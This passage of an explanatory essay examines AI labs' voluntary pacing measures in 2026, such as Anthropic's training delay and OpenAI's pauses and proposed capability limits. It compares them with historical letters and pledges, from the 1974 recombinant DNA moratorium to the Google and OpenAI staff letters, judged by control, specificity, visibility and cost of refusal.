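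Amodei thought a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also thought companies that obeyed it should still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He was less impressed by Amodei's strategy of leading the industry by example, because he thought Anthropic's safety standards were still badly inadequate and that trying to stay ahead encourages everyone else to race.

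Anthropic also acted alone, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei said that the company needed the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no specific security incident had prompted the decision. Eadicicco reported that he had also halted the general release of new advanced models.

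The delay meets the definition of restraint, and unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic chose it before something went wrong. It is too recent to judge. If a rival releases a much stronger model in December, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep waiting until January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If a lab produces a new model every 120 days, the wait adds at most 12% to the cycle. If automation shortened the cycle to 30 days, the wait could add up to 47%. The rule would therefore slow a runaway process more than ordinary development. The actual slowdown would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

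Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control". The limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would need adequate safeguards before each increase.

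Brockman's name on the essay is notable because he had given millions to a network that fights strict AI regulation. He might see no conflict, because limits agreed among labs are not state laws. Altman said he hoped the field could agree on common limits, but that doesn't bind OpenAI in the meantime.

### Whether progress slowed

Measures of capability do not yet show a slowdown. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by early September and GPT-6.2 Astra by 22 November. The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, exceeded its earlier trend in November.

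Pretraining progress also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's scores for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A lab would take almost 11 months at the older rate to cross the window from 0.70 to 0.68 that Pachocki singled out, but only about seven weeks at the new rate, which leaves little time to negotiate what should happen at the limit.

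These figures have weaknesses. OpenAI admits its sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The acceleration also began months before the July statement. Models take a long time to build, so those released in November mostly reflect decisions labs made before anyone signed. The effect of a delay like Anthropic's would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

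Spending is a better guide to what the companies expect. In early August, a week after the statement, Anthropic signed a $10 billion agreement for computing power with an AI cloud start-up, Yicai reported. In late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. At the same time Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though a delay is easier for a company that can raise that much privately.

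A lab can in principle pace its development and still invest heavily, because it needs chips for safety research and for its customers. But a company that has promised to pay for computing power must earn that money, which makes a long pause harder to afford.

### What ties these steps to the statement

The clearest connection to the July statement is in Amodei's September essay, which says his plan has "the goal of pacing the frontier" and links that phrase to the statement's website. Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay and wrote of "future pacing efforts", and Kaplan used the phrase in his title. The statement has given the labs a shared vocabulary faster than the Asilomar Principles did.

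Amodei linked to the 2026 statement, but he had already signed it, so the link shows that he still agreed with it and doesn't prove that it persuaded him or changed what the labs did. He said that faster progress and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him to slow down, and he didn't list the statement as a reason. In June, before the statement existed, Anthropic had also called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

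The incident is the most likely cause of OpenAI's first pause, because OpenAI stopped the kind of training that had become dangerous and added monitoring to detect the same behaviour. It also gave Amodei his most concrete argument. Without the breach, the labs might still have discussed pacing but would have found it harder to justify the cost to investors.

Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay, which appeared three days after the news broke, but it is unlikely to have produced the whole plan. Arranging permanent access for outsiders takes more than three days, so Anthropic had probably begun work on it earlier. The resignation did make it more awkward for Anthropic to stay silent, because its own safety lead was publicly agreeing with Coxon.

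Political pressure best explains the accord. By mid-September American politicians were discussing urgent regulation, and companies that promised to regulate themselves could hope for lighter laws. That motive fits OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI better than Anthropic, which proposed a binding law two months later.

The voluntary steps came mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had endorsed the July statement. This would be expected if the statement had influenced them, but both had also disclosed serious incidents with their own models, and Anthropic had the largest known share of worried staff. A step by a lab with few signers and no recent accident would be better evidence of the statement's influence, as would an account from inside OpenAI or Anthropic of executives weighing a delay and citing the number of their own employees who had signed.

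## Signed letters and pledges in other fields

It will take years to judge the 2026 statement, but the results of letters and pledges signed in other fields are already clear. Some changed what people did within months or even days. Others had no visible effect, although the signers were powerful or plainly sincere.

Four features help explain the difference: whether the signers controlled the act in question, how specific their demand was, whether outsiders could see who complied, and whether refusal had consequences.

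### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so some biologists worried about what might happen if altered bacteria escaped.

The biochemist Paul Berg had already given up one such experiment. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student in his Stanford laboratory, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*. Mertz and Berg dropped the plan after a scientist at another laboratory objected strongly, according to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. But by 1974 other laboratories were asking for plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, and some of them planned the same kind of experiment. Berg recalled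 in Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked". These requests are good evidence that the experiments would have gone ahead if nobody had intervened.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The 11 signers wanted an international meeting early in 1975 to decide what to do next. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated the danger and that some worthwhile research would have to wait.

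News of the request spread before it was published. Daniel Nathans, one of the signers, described it at a workshop in Belgium in May, and his audience generally agreed with it, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. David Baltimore described it at a meeting in the United States soon afterwards. A biologist who complied therefore had some reason to think that her competitors had heard the request too.

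Many scientists protested, but the halt was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg himself has used the same phrase. No inspectors visited the laboratories, so the claim depends largely on the absence of known violations. It is still believable, because biologists get credit for experiments by publishing them, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed the breach.

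### How the halt ended

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, where AI researchers drew up their own principles in 2017. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, including 51 from institutions outside the United States and 21 journalists. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day. On the last day, participants debated each section and voted on changes by a show of hands.

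A large majority of the participants agreed that most of the research could resume with suitable precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment to match four levels of risk. At the lowest level, researchers wore laboratory coats and didn't eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind airlocks, showered on the way out and used organisms that tests had shown couldn't grow outside the laboratory. The participants kept a few experiments off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs.

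The original halt lasted seven months. It was easier to accept because it covered only two types of experiment and the signers had said roughly when a meeting would reconsider it. The 2023 pause letter also had a time limit, but few of its signers could have stopped a training run.

Fear of regulation probably helped too. Quartz reports that one scientist at Asilomar warned that doing nothing would lead to a public backlash and legislation. No law passed, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976, less than two years after the voluntary halt began. The NIH paid for most of this research and could withhold money from laboratories that ignored the guidelines.

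The prospect of profit put the rules under strain. Two of the letter's signers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the basic technique for cloning genes. In November 1974, during the halt, Stanford applied on their behalf to patent it. This didn't break any promise, since the signers had agreed only to delay experiments. In 1976 Boyer co-founded the company Genentech, and several groups were soon racing to clone the gene for insulin.

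In January 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His laboratory discovered the error on 4 February but, Yi reports, kept working with the cloned genes before destroying them. An observer of Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Genentech legally got around the guidelines by building an artificial insulin gene, which fell outside them. The artificial gene also avoided the risk the guidelines addressed, because it contained no unknown fragments of natural DNA. By late 1978 the NIH was relaxing its rules, as researchers found that the dangers were smaller than they had feared.

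### A petition that never reached the president

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard circulated a petition among scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. It asked President Truman to give Japan the terms of surrender and a chance to accept them before using the bomb. Seventy scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, signed.

Officials never passed the petition on to Truman. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. The government didn't start to declassify the petition until 1957, so the signers couldn't win public support for it either.

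The scientists' demand was clear, and the whole world would have seen whether Truman met it. But the signers had no say over how he used the bomb, and he could ignore them without consequence. By the first test on 16 July, they had already finished the work that made them indispensable, so a threat to stop work would have been much more powerful two years earlier.

In 1955, Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and nine others signed a manifesto that urged world leaders to settle disputes peacefully. They also called for a conference of scientists, which took place in Pugwash, Canada, in 1957. Governments kept building nuclear weapons, but scientists could meet without any government changing its policy.

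### What companies did after signing pledges

When hundreds of companies sign the same pledge, researchers can compare them with companies that did not sign, whereas historians can study a letter like Szilard's only as a single case.

In August 2019 the heads of 181 companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. Since 1997 the association had held that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. The signers now promised to "deliver value to all" of their stakeholders, including workers and local communities.

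Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) argued in *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* that chief executives who meant to change their companies' purpose would first have consulted their boards, but almost none had asked their boards to approve the statement. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) reviewed documents from the 128 American public companies that had joined the statement. They found that the companies had generally not rewritten their governance rules to give stakeholders more weight, and concluded that the statement was mostly public relations.

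Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared the conduct of 141 signers with that of 3,961 other listed companies, using a database of federal penalties above $5,000. Signers are unusually large, and larger companies have more chances to break rules, so they gave more weight to non-signers that resembled the signers in size, profitability, debt and other respects.

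Suppose 80% of signers break a rule in a given year, compared with 60% of similar companies that didn't sign and 40% of all non-signers. The fair comparison is with similar companies, so the gap is 20 points, not 40. If signers and similar companies both improve by five points after the signing, the signers' improvement should not be credited to the pledge.

Signers were 21.2 percentage points more likely than similar companies to have broken a federal rule in the years compared, 2018 and 2020. For environmental rules alone, the gap was 10.8 points. Signers didn't improve relative to the others after 2019, and adding data from 2017 and 2021 gave the same result. Two years may be too short for a large company to change, and the pandemic made 2020 unusual. But the signers' earlier records were worse than average, which suggests the pledge didn't describe what they were already doing.

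A third study, *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, is more favorable to the signers. It reports that they had higher ratings for social and environmental performance, both at the time and later, and were slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies scored the signers higher, but they cite evidence that these ratings mainly reflect how much a company discloses and have little to do with whether it obeys the law. Scores for AI companies that are based on the companies' own publications have the same problem. The finding about Russia doesn't depend on ratings, so it is better evidence that the signatures carried some information.

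The political scientists Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash studied a larger pledge, the United Nations Global Compact, whose members promise to respect human rights and the environment. The UN relies mainly on shared norms and learning to get members to keep their promises. Berliner and Prakash followed about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010 and tried several ways to account for companies choosing whether to join. Members did worse than non-members on the aspects of human rights and environmental performance that are expensive to change, and improved only on superficial ones.

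AI labs have similarly been more willing to publish safety frameworks than to keep promises to pause. Still, even a weak pledge may have some use. Companies in the UN Global Compact seem more likely than other companies to respond when someone accuses them of violating human rights, perhaps because critics can quote their promise back to them.

### Two letters to a single employer

In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the Pentagon drone programme, and about a dozen resigned (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). The signers wanted Google to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a clear policy against building "warfare technology". The Intercept (2018) reported that more than 700 academics backed them in a separate letter.

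On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The employees got most of what they wanted within about two months, though Google let the contract expire instead of cancelling it. Google also adopted a narrower weapons policy than they had demanded, and later dropped that policy.

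In 2026 a similar letter failed to stop a deal that let the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 Google employees signed it, and the total later reached about 1,000. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) gives several reasons why the employees had less influence than before. Layoffs had weakened resignation threats, and a former employee said that Google had shut down internal mailing lists after Maven, which made it harder to organise. Some staff didn't know about the letter.

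Google's rivals OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after Anthropic refused. Google risked losing engineers if it kept the contract in 2018, but by 2026 it probably had more to fear from the government if it turned the contract down.

The most effective letter came from OpenAI's staff. On Friday 17 November 2023, the company's board dismissed Sam Altman. By the end of Monday, 747 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that all the current directors resign after appointing two new independent ones, and that Altman and Greg Brockman return. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, also signed.

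The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, as City AM's *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns* reported. Employees could leave without ending up out of work, and the board would then be running an almost empty company. The directors held out at first, but Altman was back by 22 November. The staff didn't get everything they wanted. Bret Taylor, whom they had suggested as a director, became chairman, but one member of the old board, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on, as Taylor (2023) confirmed.

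Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the letter alone may not have been enough. Many employees also stood to lose much of the value of their equity if the company collapsed. The case shows how much power a lab's staff can have, although they used it to bring back a chief executive rather than to make the company more careful.

### The four features compared

| Letter or pledge | Did the signers control the act? | Was the demand specific? | Could outsiders see compliance? | Did refusal have a price? | Result |
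|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg letter, 1974 | Partly; they did such research themselves | Yes | Mostly, through publications | Little until 1976, then NIH money | No known breach in seven months |
| Szilard's petition, 1945 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Never reached Truman |
| Business Roundtable, 2019 | Yes | No | Barely | No | No relative improvement in legal violations |
| UN Global Compact, 2000–2010 | Yes | Only in part | Partly | Very little | Cheap improvements only |
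| Google staff, 2018 | No, but they could withhold work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contract lapsed |
| Google staff, 2026 | No, and few threatened to leave | Yes | Hardly; the networks are classified | Little | Deal went ahead |
| OpenAI staff, 2023 | No, but they could withhold work | Yes | Yes | Very high | Altman returned in five days |

Control isn't enough by itself. The chief executives who signed the Business Roundtable statement had more power over their companies than any other signers in the table, but they hadn't promised to do anything specific. Szilard found that a specific demand isn't enough either.

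In the three successful cases, the signers wanted something specific and could either do it themselves or withhold something the decision-maker needed. The two Google letters are the most useful comparison because the employer was the same. By 2026 Google had less to lose by refusing, but it had also become harder to see whether the company complied, and the political climate had changed, so nobody can say how much each change mattered. Seven well-known cases are also too few to prove a rule.

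### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

Berg's letter is the most encouraging precedent for people who want AI labs to slow down, but the biologists gave up much less than a lab would. In 1975 Berg and colleagues wrote that the new techniques still had no practical application. A biologist who waited risked losing credit for a discovery, while a lab would have to stop improving the products that bring in its revenue. The insulin race suggests that even the biologists became less careful once they were close to having a product.

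Far fewer labs develop frontier AI than could work with recombinant DNA in 1974, which should make an agreement easier. But most of the American biologists depended on one public agency that had no stake in which lab got results first. AI labs depend on investors who want them to grow, and the Chinese labs answer to a different government. If one biologist had broken the 1974 pause, the others would have lost little by continuing to wait, but a frontier lab that waited while a rival went ahead might never catch up.

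Biologists also had to publish to benefit from their experiments, whereas an AI lab can train a model in secret and use it to build the next one. Biologists already knew how to contain dangerous germs, so they could reasonably expect a few months of discussion to produce useful precautions. AI researchers have no established method for containing a system more capable than they are.

OpenAI's 2023 letter is a better guide to what a lab's staff could achieve, but its circumstances would be hard to repeat. Only a small minority of OpenAI's employees signed Pacing the Frontier, and it contained no threat to resign. Employees who demanded a slowdown might reduce the value of their own shares. They would also have nowhere obvious to go, since joining a rival that was still racing would only speed it up.

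Their leverage may not last, either. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that automation was already making it harder for tech workers to resist in the way that had ended Google's involvement in Project Maven. If AI systems take over most of the research at a lab, as the 2026 signers expect, its managers will have less to fear from a mass resignation. Szilard's colleagues were in much the same position in July 1945, when their employer no longer needed them to finish the bomb.
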